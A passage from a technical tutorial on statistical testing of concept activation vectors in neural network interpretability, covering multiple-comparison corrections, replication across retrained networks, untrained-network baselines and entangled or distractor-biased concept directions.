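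Benjamini-Hochberg usually controls the false discovery rate well when tests are correlated, but two-sided tests of correlated scores don't always meet the conditions under which this control is proven. The dependence can also be more complicated when the analyst fits concepts against one another, as Kim and colleagues do in many of their experiments. A vector that separates stripes from dots and meshes shares images with the vector that separates dots from stripes and meshes, but the stripe and dot images switch sides.

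The max-statistic method controls the family-wise error rate (FWER) by comparing each score with the distribution of the most extreme score in the whole family expected by chance. It measures the dependence between scores instead of assuming the worst case.

1. Draw one random concept for each real concept. Score them at every layer, class and network in the family, against the same random sets as the real concepts.
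2. Repeat step 1 *M* times, so that each test has *M* chance scores.
3. Take the distance of each real and chance score from the chance value, and divide it by the standard deviation of the chance scores for that test.
4. From each repetition, keep only the largest of these ratios.
5. For each real concept and test, count the *b* repetitions whose largest ratio is at least as high as the real one. The corrected p-value is (b + 1) ÷ (M + 1).

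Step 3 divides by each layer's standard deviation because the spread of chance scores differs between layers. At a late layer where every score is 0 or 1, the distance from 0.5 is always 0.5. Without the division, this layer would have the largest distance in every repetition, and no concept could be significant at any layer. Dividing by the layer's standard deviation of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1, while a score of 0.80 at an earlier layer with a standard deviation of 0.15 has a ratio of 2.

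Suppose the family is one concept, stripes, tested at five layers, and the analyst has scored 999 random concepts at each layer. At the best layer for stripes, 11 random concepts score at least as extremely as stripes, so the uncorrected p-value is 12/1,000, or 0.012. Bonferroni multiplies this by five, giving 0.06. The max-statistic method instead counts the random concepts that reach that score at any of the five layers. If 11 reach it at each layer, the count is between 11, if they are the same concepts every time, and 55, if they are all different. With a count of 30, the corrected p-value is 31/1,000, or 0.031, so stripes is significant at the 0.05 level.

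This version is usually slightly too strict, because random concepts drawn separately don't resemble one another as stripes and zigzags do. If each image has labels for several concepts, as in the bird photographs that Schnoor and colleagues used, the analyst can instead run a permutation test that gives each image another image's complete list of labels. This shuffle preserves how often concepts occur together.

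### How many permutations a correction needs

A permutation test with *M* shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/(M + 1). With 200 tests, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/200, or 0.00025, so the analyst needs at least 3,999 shuffles for each test and almost 800,000 in all. Pfau and colleagues note that the worst-case running time grows with the square of the number of layers, because doubling the number of layers doubles both the number of tests and the number of shuffles each test needs.

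With the minimum of 3,999 shuffles, a concept fails the test if even one shuffled score is as extreme as the real one. A concept whose true p-value is 0.0001, well below the threshold, will therefore fail about one time in three. With 19,999 shuffles, the same concept can have up to four such scores and still pass, which will happen about 95 percent of the time.

The analyst can save shuffles by stopping a test early. With a maximum of 3,999 shuffles per test, the analyst can stop at the first shuffled score that is as extreme as the real one. For a concept with meaningless labels, this takes about nine shuffles on average. If 180 of the 200 concepts have meaningless labels and the other 20 need all their shuffles, the total falls from about 800,000 shuffles to about 82,000.

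Benjamini-Hochberg can work with fewer shuffles if there are many real effects. With 499 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.002. For 200 tests, that is too high for a single discovery but low enough if at least eight tests reach it, because the threshold at rank 8 is 8 × 0.00025, or 0.002. The max-statistic method compares each score with the distribution of maxima, so its smallest corrected p-value with M repetitions is 1/(M + 1), regardless of the number of tests. With 999 repetitions, that is 0.001, and 200 tests require about 200,000 scores.

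A bootstrap also limits how small a p-value can be. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) doesn't use concept vectors, but it reports both this limit and the sizes of its comparison families. Its 1,000 bootstrap samples give a smallest two-sided p-value of 2/1,001, or just under 0.002, and it applies Benjamini-Hochberg to families of 6 to 24 comparisons. With that many samples, an isolated discovery is barely possible in a family of 24, where it needs a p-value of 0.0021 or less, and would be impossible in a family of 26.

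The problem is worse when each null score requires training a new network. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* uses 18 classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses as a null distribution. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/19, or 0.053, which is above 0.05 even before correction.

### What a correction can't repair

Every correction assumes that the p-values are valid. In Pfau and colleagues' negative controls, a Bonferroni correction reduced the false positive rate to zero for RCAV with its permutation test but left it at 100 percent for TCAV with its t-test.

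The t-test behaves this way because its p-values for meaningless concepts are often far below any corrected threshold. In the earlier linear example with 500 runs, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.00025, the Bonferroni threshold for 200 tests, reduces the t-test's false-positive rate only from 91 to 84 percent. Across 200 tests of meaningless concepts, Bonferroni should keep the expected number of false positives at 0.05 or less, but here it would be 168.

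An analyst can also make up for a stricter threshold by adding runs. The concept that averaged 0.53 in the earlier example needs 46 runs to reach significance at 0.05 and about 160 at 0.00025, so with 500 runs it remains significant after the correction.

The permutation test's zero false positives after correction are encouraging but rest on little data. The figures probably come from 35 tests (three textures and four colours at five layers each), with three false positives before the correction. More importantly, a correction is meant to limit the chance of any error in a family of tests, and there are only two families here. Two families without an error would be unsurprising even if the true FWER were 50 percent. Pfau and colleagues also give no corrected rate for TCAV scores combined with a permutation test. The uncorrected rate for that combination was 60 percent, so it isn't clear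 whether a correction would have been enough.

The melanoma study is a second example, and it uses a method other than TCAV. A generative model increases one concept in a skin image step by step, and the researchers test whether the classifier's output follows. Each test uses the generated image series as its sample, and the researchers apply Benjamini-Hochberg to the seven concepts. In the 18 classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses, 13 percent of the tests still found a significant positive effect. A sound two-sided test at 0.05 would find one about 2.5 percent of the time even without a correction. A network trained on shuffled labels may still respond slightly to pigmentation, and with enough image series that response becomes significant. A significant result may correctly show that this particular network responds to the concept, but it doesn't show that the network learned the concept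 from the diagnoses.

### How published studies define the family

Madsen and colleagues apply Bonferroni separately to each of their three experiments on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Their charts show five concepts at five layers in two of the experiments and ten concepts at five layers in the third. Madsen and colleagues don't state how many tests they correct for in each experiment. If they count every concept at every layer, the threshold is 0.002 for the two five-concept experiments (25 tests each) and 0.001 for the ten-concept one (50 tests). Correcting for all 100 tests together would lower the threshold to 0.0005.

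Activity in the motor cortex of the right half of the brain, which controls the left hand, counted significantly towards "left fist movement" at all five layers. A pattern like this is more convincing than one significant result out of 50. Some of their other conclusions rely on differences in significance between layers. In the network that detects seizures, one type of brain wave was significant only at the first layer tested, and they suggest that later layers filter out irrelevant signals. But with a threshold of 0.002, a concept with a p-value of 0.001 at one layer and 0.003 at the next is significant only at the first, although the evidence is almost the same. To claim that two layers differ, the analyst has to test the difference between their scores and include that test in the correction for multiple comparisons.

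The melanoma study's TCAV analysis runs many more tests, 1,456 in total. It tests seven concepts in 26 classifiers under eight settings, which combine two layers, two kinds of concept set and two groups of target images. The researchers apply Benjamini-Hochberg separately to the seven tests for each classifier and setting, which gives 208 groups. If no concept had any effect, about 10 of these groups would still contain a false positive.

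The study, however, uses results from eight settings rather than relying on single p-values. Its main check used 16 classifiers, each trained to recognise one known concept. TCAV succeeded with a classifier only if that concept had the highest average score and was significant in at least six of the eight settings. It succeeded with 11 of the 16. Requiring agreement across settings guards against isolated false positives, but the settings aren't independent because they share images and a network.

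Studies of language models define their families of tests differently. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares several methods for detecting environmental, social and governance topics from a model's activations. For each comparison, it applies Holm's procedure across 12 combinations of model and topic. With 10,000 bootstrap samples, its smallest p-value is about 0.0002, far below Holm's first threshold of 0.0042. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) tests how concept activations change when a model moves from one group of related items to another. It tests each layer separately and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure across the layers of each model. This corrects for the number of layers in a model, but not for the number of models.

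### Screening hundreds of random directions

In all these studies, the analyst chooses the concepts first. Janik and Sankaran (2022), in *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, instead propose testing hundreds of random directions in a layer and then looking at what the significant ones represent. Geneticists do something similar when they test thousands of genes to find the few linked to a disease.

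Their simplest version scores each candidate direction with TCAV, compares the score with those of random reference directions and applies Benjamini-Hochberg to the p-values. But they draw the candidates and the reference directions in the same way, so the null hypothesis that a candidate is no different from a random direction is true for every candidate, and any discovery is a false positive.

Janik and Sankaran raise a different problem. In some directions, every input of the class has a positive sensitivity, and they write that the p-value "must be zero". Their own formula gives another answer:

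p = share of reference directions whose TCAV score is at least as high as the candidate's

A direction with only positive sensitivities has a TCAV score of 1. The formula counts the reference directions that also score 1, so the p-value is 0.3 if 300 out of 1,000 do, and zero only if none do. Where the rest of the network is linear, about half the reference directions score 1 and the p-value is about 0.5. The remark would be correct if the formula counted only higher scores, since no score can exceed 1. The TCAV score does work badly here, but the reason is that all candidates with a score of 1 tie, however strong their effects are.

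They therefore switch to another measure, the standard deviation of the sensitivities over all inputs, and another method, the local false discovery rate. This rate estimates how likely a single result is to be false:

local FDR = expected number of null directions near a value ÷ number of all directions near that value

If 20 directions have a standard deviation near some value and two would be expected there under the null distribution, the local false discovery rate (FDR) at that value is 2/20, or 0.10. The method assumes that most directions are irrelevant and estimates the null distribution from the bulk of the results, so it needs no reference directions.

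Janik and Sankaran tried the method on a small network with 20 hidden units that sorts points in a square into three classes: a disc in the middle, and the areas above and below it. They screened 500 random directions. For the upper and lower areas, whose shared boundary is mostly a horizontal line, the directions flagged as interesting were mostly vertical. For the disc, the flagged directions varied widely, as expected for a circular boundary. Janik and Sankaran call this a qualitative validation in a simple setting. They don't say how many of the 500 directions they flagged or measure how many of those were false positives.

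The standard deviation is also zero for any direction that raises the class's output by the same amount for every input, however strong the effect. The assumption of a large null group is doubtful too, because a random direction in 20 dimensions contains a little of every feature, so there may be no clear line between relevant and irrelevant directions.

Janik and Sankaran present the screen as a way to find candidates, not to confirm them. To confirm one, the analyst would have to work out what the direction seems to represent, collect new images of that concept and run an ordinary test on them. If this second test uses only new data, the analyst needs to correct only for the candidates taken forward, so ten concepts from a screen of 500 directions would need a correction for ten tests.

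## Testing across several models

All the tests so far concern one trained network. A second network of the same kind, trained on the same pictures from different random starting weights, may be just as accurate but use stripes differently. A p-value from the first network can't show this, however many runs it is based on.

### Three claims and what counts as an observation

Analysts need different data for different claims about a concept's importance. A report that stripes matter for recognizing zebras could mean that this trained network uses stripes, or that networks trained this way use them. A third possible claim is that model A uses stripes more than model B, where "model" can mean one trained network or a way of training networks.

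| Claim | What the analyst must redraw | One observation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This trained network uses stripes | Concept images and random sets | One independent concept image |
| Networks trained this way use stripes | The network, by training it again | One trained network |
| Network A uses stripes more than network B | Concept images and random sets, with the same draw for both | The difference between the two scores for one draw |
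| Networks trained like A use stripes more than networks trained like B | Both networks, by training each again | One trained network |

Resampling images within one network supports only the first claim, because all of it happens after the network's own training has finished.

Treating 500 runs on one network as 500 observations of a training method is a mistake biologists call pseudoreplication. *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020) defines it as having more data points than genuine replicates and analysing the data points as if they were independent. For example, 100 measurements from each of two mice give 200 data points but only two animals. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found the mistake in 12 percent of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it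 in another 36 percent.

### Training the network again

To support the second claim, the analyst trains several networks that differ only in their training seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. The concept images, random sets and class images stay the same. The analyst fits new CAVs in each network, because an activation that responds to stripes in one network may respond to grass in the next. The analyst then averages each network's scores over all its runs to get one number per network.

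If the networks' true scores vary with variance σ²_net and the runs within a network with variance σ²_run, the average over *k* networks with *r* runs each has the variance

σ²_net ÷ k + σ²_run ÷ (k × r)

More runs reduce only the second term. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.10 between networks and 0.08 between runs.

| Networks | Runs per network | Standard error of the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
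| 1 | 500 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.023 |

The 500 runs on a single network would give a standard error of 0.08 ÷ √500, or 0.004, about 28 times too small for a claim about the training method.

The simplest test across networks is the sign test, which only asks whether each network's average is above or below 0.5. If both were equally likely, the probability that *n* networks would all fall on the same side is

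p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

If five networks are tested and all agree, p is 0.0625, which isn't significant at 0.05. With six, p is 0.031. A significant result with one exception takes at least nine networks, where p is 0.039. Even if all five networks show a positive effect, it remains quite uncertain whether another would, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of networks with a positive effect runs from 48 to 100 percent.

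A t-test on the network averages has more power because it uses their sizes. Suppose five networks score 0.84, 0.71, 0.90, 0.58 and 0.77. Their mean is 0.76 and their standard deviation is 0.12, so t is 4.7 and the p-value is 0.009, compared with 0.0625 for the sign test. But the t-test assumes that the averages are roughly normal, and five numbers are too few to check that.

Agreement between networks also doesn't prove that the concept is meaningful. A random concept that contains many pictures of grassland could raise the zebra score in every network. The analyst should therefore compare the score for stripes with the scores for random concepts, averaged over the same networks.

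The phrase "trained this way" also needs a definition. Many networks go through long general training, called pretraining, and then shorter training for a specific task, called fine-tuning. Five networks that share the same pretraining are five replicates of the fine-tuning but only one of the pretraining. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) measures how similar the visual concepts in two networks are. For classifiers of bird photographs, changing the fine-tuning seed gave an average similarity of about 0.89, while two networks with different pretraining methods had a similarity of only about 0.80. The comparison covers just two seeds, but it suggests that repeating only the fine-tuning can miss a large part of the variation.

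### An electrocardiogram study with five networks

Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) show in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* how much a training seed can matter. Their network detects atrial fibrillation (AF), a heart rhythm disorder, from ten-second windows of an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The data are 84 recordings of about a day each. On patients left out of training, the network scored a random AF window higher than a random non-AF window 97.6 percent of the time.

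They tested three concepts at three depths of the network, making nine combinations. The concepts were irregular spacing between heartbeats, the share of abnormal ("ectopic") beats, and the distance in time to a change of rhythm. In each of 200 trials, they sampled up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 without it, then fitted one CAV to these windows and another to randomly labelled windows. They compared the 200 concept scores with the 200 random ones using a permutation test, and applied a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for the nine combinations.

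This permutation test shuffles the finished scores rather than the window labels, so, like a t-test, it becomes more sensitive as the number of trials grows. With 200 scores on each side, a difference in means of about a fifth of a standard deviation is enough for significance at 0.05 before correction. Jennah and colleagues acknowledge that the 200 trials are not replicates of the training.

AF windows naturally contain more irregular heartbeats, so a CAV for irregularity might simply separate AF from non-AF. To prevent this, the researchers refitted every CAV using only non-AF windows. Six of the nine results stayed the same, one changed direction, one lost significance and one gained it. After this control, eight of the nine combinations were significant in the original network, so someone who had trained only that network would have had eight findings to report.

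They then trained four more networks with different seeds, using the same data split and settings, and compared each with the original. A combination "replicates" if it is significant in the same direction in all five networks. It is a "reversal" if it is significant in the original and significant in the opposite direction in at least one other. All other combinations are "inconclusive".

| Concept | Depth | Networks significantly positive | Networks significantly negative | Not significant | Published label |
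| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irregular timing | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 | Replicates |
| Irregular timing | Middle | 2 | 2 | 1 | Reversal |
| Irregular timing | Final | 3 | 0 | 2 | Inconclusive |
| Ectopic beats | Early | 5 | 0 | 0 | Replicates |
| Ectopic beats | Middle | 3 | 2 | 0 | Reversal |
| Ectopic beats | Final | 4 | 0 | 1 | Inconclusive |
| Distance to rhythm change | Early | 2 | 3 | 0 | Reversal |
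| Distance to rhythm change | Middle | 0 | 4 | 1 | Replicates |
| Distance to rhythm change | Final | 2 | 2 | 1 | Reversal |

The study reports three results as replicated, two as inconclusive and four as unstable in direction. One of the three replicated results, the distance to a rhythm change at the middle depth, doesn't meet the study's own criterion because it was not significant in the original network. Counting it as inconclusive leaves two replicated results and three inconclusive ones. Only two of the eight findings from the original network therefore held in all five networks, both at the early depth.

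The criterion makes a reversal easier to find than a replication, since a reversal needs only one network to disagree and a replication needs all five to agree. Replication also gets harder as the number of networks grows. If 95 percent of networks agree on a direction, five networks will all agree on it 77 percent of the time, but 20 networks only 36 percent of the time. When Jennah and colleagues required two networks to disagree for a reversal, all four reversals remained. They write that only one would remain if they required three, but their results show two: ectopic beats at the middle depth and distance to a rhythm change at the early depth.

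The directions alone, including those that were not significant, show a similar pattern. All five networks agree on three combinations, split three to two on five, and split four to one on the last. If every direction were a coin toss, we would expect about 0.6 unanimous combinations, so three is more than chance would usually produce, although the combinations aren't independent. Each unanimous result on its own has a sign-test p-value of 0.0625. A combination would need nine unanimous networks to pass a Bonferroni correction for nine tests.

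This small case study used one type of network, one data set and five seeds. It shows that retraining a network can change the direction of a significant score, but not how often this happens elsewhere. Jennah and colleagues report only the direction and significance of the five networks' scores, not the scores themselves, so some reversals may be between values just above and just below chance. They also don't report how accurate the four retrained networks were or how well each CAV separated the windows. A poorly trained network or an inaccurate CAV could explain some of the disagreement.

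### Comparing two models

If stripes are significant in network A but not in network B, that doesn't show that A uses stripes more, because each test compares one network with chance, not with the other network. Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, point out that this problem isn't limited to results just above and just below a threshold. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog, gives an example with p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Most people would call the first strong evidence and the second no evidence. These p-values correspond to estimates 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If the two experiments are equally precise, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of each estimate, so the difference is only about 1.1 standard errors from zero, with a p-value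 of about 0.28.

As with two layers, the analyst has to test the difference itself, and it helps to use the same images for both networks.

1. Choose one concept set, one set of class images and *n* random sets. Choose a layer in each network without looking at the concept's scores.
2. For each random set, fit one CAV in A and one in B, and compute both TCAV scores.
3. Subtract B's score from A's. This gives *n* differences.
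4. Run a one-sample t-test on the differences, with zero in place of 0.5.

Pairing helps because an unusual random set may shift both scores in the same direction, and subtracting one score from the other then cancels the shift. Suppose that over ten random sets, A averages 0.62 and B averages 0.56, each with a standard error of 0.04. Testing each average separately against 0.5 gives a p-value of 0.015 for A and 0.17 for B. The p-value for the difference between A and B depends on how strongly the paired scores correlate.

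| Correlation between A's and B's scores | Standard error of the difference | t | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.057 | 1.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.025 | 2.4 | 0.04 |

The separate results for A and B are the same in every row, so they can't settle whether the networks differ.

Like the standard test, the paired test covers only one set of concept images. To draw a conclusion about stripes in general, the analyst should also bootstrap the concept images, using the same resampled images in both networks, and report a 95 percent interval for the difference. The analyst can also measure the gap between A and B for many random concepts. If it is as large for many of them as it is for stripes, the networks may just differ in how they respond to any direction.

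Even when the difference in scores is real, a higher score for A means that stripes raise the zebra output for a larger share of the images, not that they raise it by more. A's score may also be more extreme only because the analyst chose a layer nearer the output in A than in the other model.

To compare two training methods, the analyst trains several networks with each and uses one average score per network. A permutation test can then shuffle which networks belong to which method. With three networks per method there are 20 possible groupings, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, and the difference can't be significant at the 0.05 level however far apart the scores are. With four networks per method there are 70 groupings, and the smallest p-value is 2/70, or 0.029.

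### Untrained networks as a baseline

An untrained network, whose weights are random, hasn't learned any concepts. If a method finds a concept there, finding the same concept in a trained network is not evidence that the network learned it in training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues for this baseline. Its title refers to a brain-imaging experiment reported in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. Then they tested whether the signal in each voxel, one of the small blocks into which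 the scanner divides the brain, differed between the photographs and rest.

In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues used an uncorrected threshold of 0.001 and found an 81-cubic-millimetre cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass that threshold by chance. When the researchers controlled either the false discovery rate or the family-wise error rate, no voxel was significant, even at an error rate of 25 percent.

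Méloux and colleagues did something similar with BERT, a language model from 2018. They gave it random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components of the activations (the directions in which they vary most) correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. They also trained a probe, a classifier like the one that produces a CAV, on the activations, and it predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance.

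The correlations resemble the salmon's active voxels, and a correction for multiple tests should remove most of them. It wouldn't remove the probe's success, because random weights preserve some of the information in the input. "Wonderful" and "awful" still produce different activations, and a classifier can learn which activations go with positive reviews and which go with negative ones. The probe therefore detects real information about sentiment that the network never learned.

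In an appendix, Méloux and colleagues describe a test that uses untrained networks as the null distribution.

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a measure of success, such as the probe's accuracy.
2. Make *B* copies of the network with new random weights.
3. Apply the same method to each copy, including fitting a new probe.
4. Count the *b* copies that do at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is (b + 1) ÷ (B + 1).

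The analyst uses the formula for a permutation test but randomises the network's weights instead of the concept labels. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 randomised copies of the network and just under 0.01 with 100.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test with 100 untrained copies on three tasks. For sentiment, they used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the untrained copies. The advantage over the copies grew towards the later layers, so training may well add something that the test lacked the power to detect. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers beat the copies. Méloux and colleagues stress that the other layers also contain part-of-speech information, much of which is already available from the individual words.

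The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small language model called Pythia-160m. This time they kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word at the start, and randomised only the layers that process them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates, and the output of the randomised layers explained about 38 percent. The final layers of the trained network did clearly better than the randomised ones, so the trained layers had learned something about geography beyond what the embeddings contained.

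These experiments concern probe accuracy, which corresponds to the accuracy of a CAV's classifier. The same steps work for a TCAV score if success is measured by the score's distance from 0.5. The scores of untrained networks average 0.5, by the same symmetry as those of random concepts, as long as the zebra output's initial weights are equally likely to be positive or negative. Their spread has to be estimated from the untrained copies. If many of these copies score close to 0 or 1 for stripes, a trained network's score of 0.80 is weak evidence that it learned to use stripes, even if random concepts in the trained network rarely score that high. Random concepts only test whether stripes stand out within one network, so untrained copies are needed to test whether the score is unusual for a network that has learned nothing.

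Untrained copies take little compute to produce. The melanoma study's 18 classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses took far more, but unlike untrained copies, they had learned to respond to features of skin images. Méloux and colleagues list other options, including partly trained networks and networks with only some layers randomised, and advise researchers to report which one they chose, because each tests something different.

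Pfau and colleagues considered using untrained networks to measure how often a test gives false positives. An untrained network doesn't use any concept to recognise a class, so any significant result is a false positive. They caution, however, that CAVs are often less accurate in untrained networks, so a low false-positive rate there may not carry over to trained ones. If a classifier barely separates striped images from random ones, its CAV will be much like a random concept's, and even a poor test may find nothing significant.

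One way around this is to randomise only the layers after the one where the analyst fits the CAV. The activations at that layer don't change, so the CAV and its accuracy stay the same and only the gradients differ. The comparison tests whether the trained later layers respond to stripes more consistently than random ones would. It can't test whether training taught the earlier layers to represent stripes, because those layers are the same in every copy.

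## Separating a concept's own effect from that of related concepts

A test can be valid, corrected for every comparison and repeated in several networks, and still mislead about stripes, because none of this ensures that the CAV labelled "striped" points only towards stripes. Suppose a layer has two activations, one that responds to stripes and one to black-and-white colouring, and the network recognises zebras by their colouring alone. Its gradient is then (0, 1) for every zebra image. If the analyst's striped pictures are mostly black and white, their average might exceed that of the random images by 3 on both activations, which makes the CAV about (0.71, 0.71). The sensitivity is then 0.71 for every image, so stripes score 1 although the network doesn't use them to recognise zebras.

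A new random set would change this CAV slightly, but its second entry would stay positive and the score would still be 1. This error is the same in every run, so it doesn't average out as random errors do, and more runs make the wrong answer look more certain. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help, because it only requires a smaller p-value, which the t-test will produce. Bootstrapping the concept images doesn't help either, because every resample is also mostly black and white.

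### When two concepts share a direction

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled with a second concept if it also separates images that show the second concept from images that don't. To study the problem, they created Elements, a set of artificial images that each contain four objects of varying colour, shape and texture. They trained a small network on each of three versions:

- E1, in which all combinations of colour, shape and texture are equally likely
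- E2, in which triangles are the only red shape
- E3, in which every red object is a triangle and every triangle is red

They then compared CAVs by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two CAVs point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in E1 and a small positive similarity in E2. In E3 they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

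Even the small similarity in E2 affected the TCAV scores. The class "striped triangles" depends only on texture and shape, and in E1 only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high at several layers, but in E2 "red" scored high as well. Nicolson and colleagues call this score misleading, because the network recognised the striped triangles in all 2,374 test images that contained them and so probably doesn't rely on red. This accuracy doesn't rule out reliance on red, however, because every red object in E2 is a triangle, and a network that used red as evidence for a triangle would make no mistakes on these images. Red striped squares, which E2 doesn't contain, would be a better test.

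Some of the entanglement probably comes from the concept images rather than the network. The images for "red" contain only combinations that occur in the data set, which in E2 means red triangles. A CAV fitted to them would point partly towards triangles even if the network represented colour and shape separately.

Concepts that exclude each other can also share a CAV. Each object in Elements has one colour, and the CAVs for red, green and blue pointed partly away from one another. The "red" CAV therefore also represents "not blue" and "not green", so a high score for red may partly reflect a negative effect of blue. The pattern was weaker in the version of Elements with six colours. Nicolson and colleagues doubt that it is common in photographs, where concepts rarely form such mutually exclusive sets.

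### The same label at different layers and positions

The meaning of a CAV also changes from layer to layer. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if adding one at an earlier layer has exactly the same effect as adding the other at a later layer, for every input. They prove that this is possible only if the function between the layers is the sum of a linear function and a periodic one whose period equals the first CAV, which is very unlikely in ordinary networks. In a ResNet-50, the researchers adjusted the later vector to match the earlier CAV as closely as possible, and some error remained. The error was larger for the ordinary "striped" CAVs from the two layers, but smaller than for random ones, so the two CAVs are related but not equivalent.

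The TCAV scores show that differences between layers can matter, although small departures from exact agreement on every input would do little harm. In Elements, "cross" counted towards the class "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at the next, although the classifiers for shapes were more than 93 percent accurate at every layer. In the ResNet-50, stripes counted towards "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but seemed to have no effect at earlier ones, with accuracies above 96 percent at every layer. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that tests at two layers measure the same thing. Nicolson and colleagues also generated images that fit the "car" CAV at each layer. Those for early layers contained box-like shapes, and those for later layers contained recognisable parts of cars.

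The concept's position in the images is a third source of error. Image classifiers usually use convolutional layers, which have a separate group of activations for each region of the image. If all the concept images show stripes on the left, the CAV has large entries for the left and small ones for the right, so it represents "stripes on the left". The researchers trained a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left" and fitted CAVs to stripes on each side. For that class, the "stripes on the left" CAV scored high, while the "stripes on the right" CAV's score often didn't differ significantly from random.

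An analyst can see this by computing the length of the part of the CAV that belongs to each region, which Nicolson and colleagues call the spatial norm, and plotting the lengths as a map. In the ResNet-50, the map for a single "striped" CAV was uneven, but the unevenness changed with the random set and disappeared in the average of many CAVs. More runs remove unevenness that comes from the random sets, but not unevenness that comes from the concept images.

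### A plausible result that failed the checks

Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, checking that the similarities between CAVs make sense, and plotting the spatial norms. They tried these checks on a ResNet-50 they had trained to detect melanoma. The concepts were 12 signs that dermatologists look for, such as regular or irregular blood vessels, and three features of the photograph that should be irrelevant: dark corners, dark borders and a ruler. They trained 30 CAVs for each concept, using 70 concept images per CAV.

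With random skin images for comparison, the classifiers for the medical signs were only 50 to 65 percent accurate. The researchers therefore compared images showing each sign with images in which a dermatologist had marked it as absent, and accuracy rose to 60 to 75 percent. The scores looked convincing because many agreed across layers, and irregular or atypical signs counted towards melanoma, as a doctor would expect.

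The similarities did not make sense, however. The CAVs for regular and irregular blood vessels should have been dissimilar, yet "regular" was more similar to "irregular" (0.11) than to any other concept. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that this is because the two CAVs share a comparison set, and they conclude that the scores for the medical signs can't be interpreted. A simpler explanation is that both CAVs partly represent "blood vessels present", since both kinds of image show blood vessels and the comparison images don't. To test for irregularity, an analyst should compare irregular vessels with regular ones.

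The ruler concept passed the accuracy check but gave contradictory scores, positive at one layer and negative at the last. This may be partly because only linear steps follow the last layer, so each CAV can only score 0 or 1 there.

### Classifiers and distractors

A CAV can point in the wrong direction even if the concept images are well chosen. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, attribute this to the classifier, which is trained to separate two groups of images. The direction that separates them best often differs from the direction in which the concept changes the activations, because the activations also contain distractors, which are variations unrelated to the concept.

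Suppose stripes raise each of two activations by 1. The first activation also varies with brightness, which is unrelated to stripes, so its standard deviation is 1, compared with 0.5 for the second. A good classifier gives less weight to the noisier activation. If the two vary independently and normally, the best weight for each is its increase divided by its variance, which gives 1 ÷ 1 = 1 and 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. Scaled to length 1, the CAV is about (0.24, 0.97), whereas the concept's own direction is (0.71, 0.71).

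Now suppose the network's output is the first activation minus the second, so its gradient is (1, −1). Adding stripes raises both activations equally and leaves the output unchanged. But the classifier's CAV gives a sensitivity of 0.24 − 0.97 = −0.73 for every image. The TCAV score is therefore 0 in nearly every run, and a t-test strongly supports the false conclusion that stripes lower the class output.

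Pahde and colleagues ran a simulation in which they rotated the distractor but kept the network and the concept fixed. When they fitted the CAV with a support vector machine, the measured sensitivity changed with the distractor's angle. They propose a pattern-based CAV, which models how the activations change with the concept label instead of predicting the label from the activations. For a concept that is either present or absent, this is the difference-of-means CAV. The sensitivity measured with this CAV stayed at zero in the simulation.

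To find out which CAVs point in the right direction in real networks, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images that differ only in the concept, for example a skin photograph with and without an inserted timestamp. The difference in activations within a pair gives the true direction for that image. In the image classifier VGG16, pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true direction than support-vector CAVs at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three data sets. The support vector machines were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, so higher classification accuracy did not mean that a CAV was closer to the true direction.

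Pahde and colleagues found the effect on TCAV scores in FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds. They defined ten classes, each by a single part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, and chose all other parts at random, so an accurate network has to use the defining part. They then measured how far each part's TCAV score was from 0.5. Because the scores range from 0 to 1, the largest possible distance is 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs reached this maximum in both networks, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while classifier-based CAVs fell short. In some wing images, noise elsewhere in the picture even made the overall sensitivity negative.

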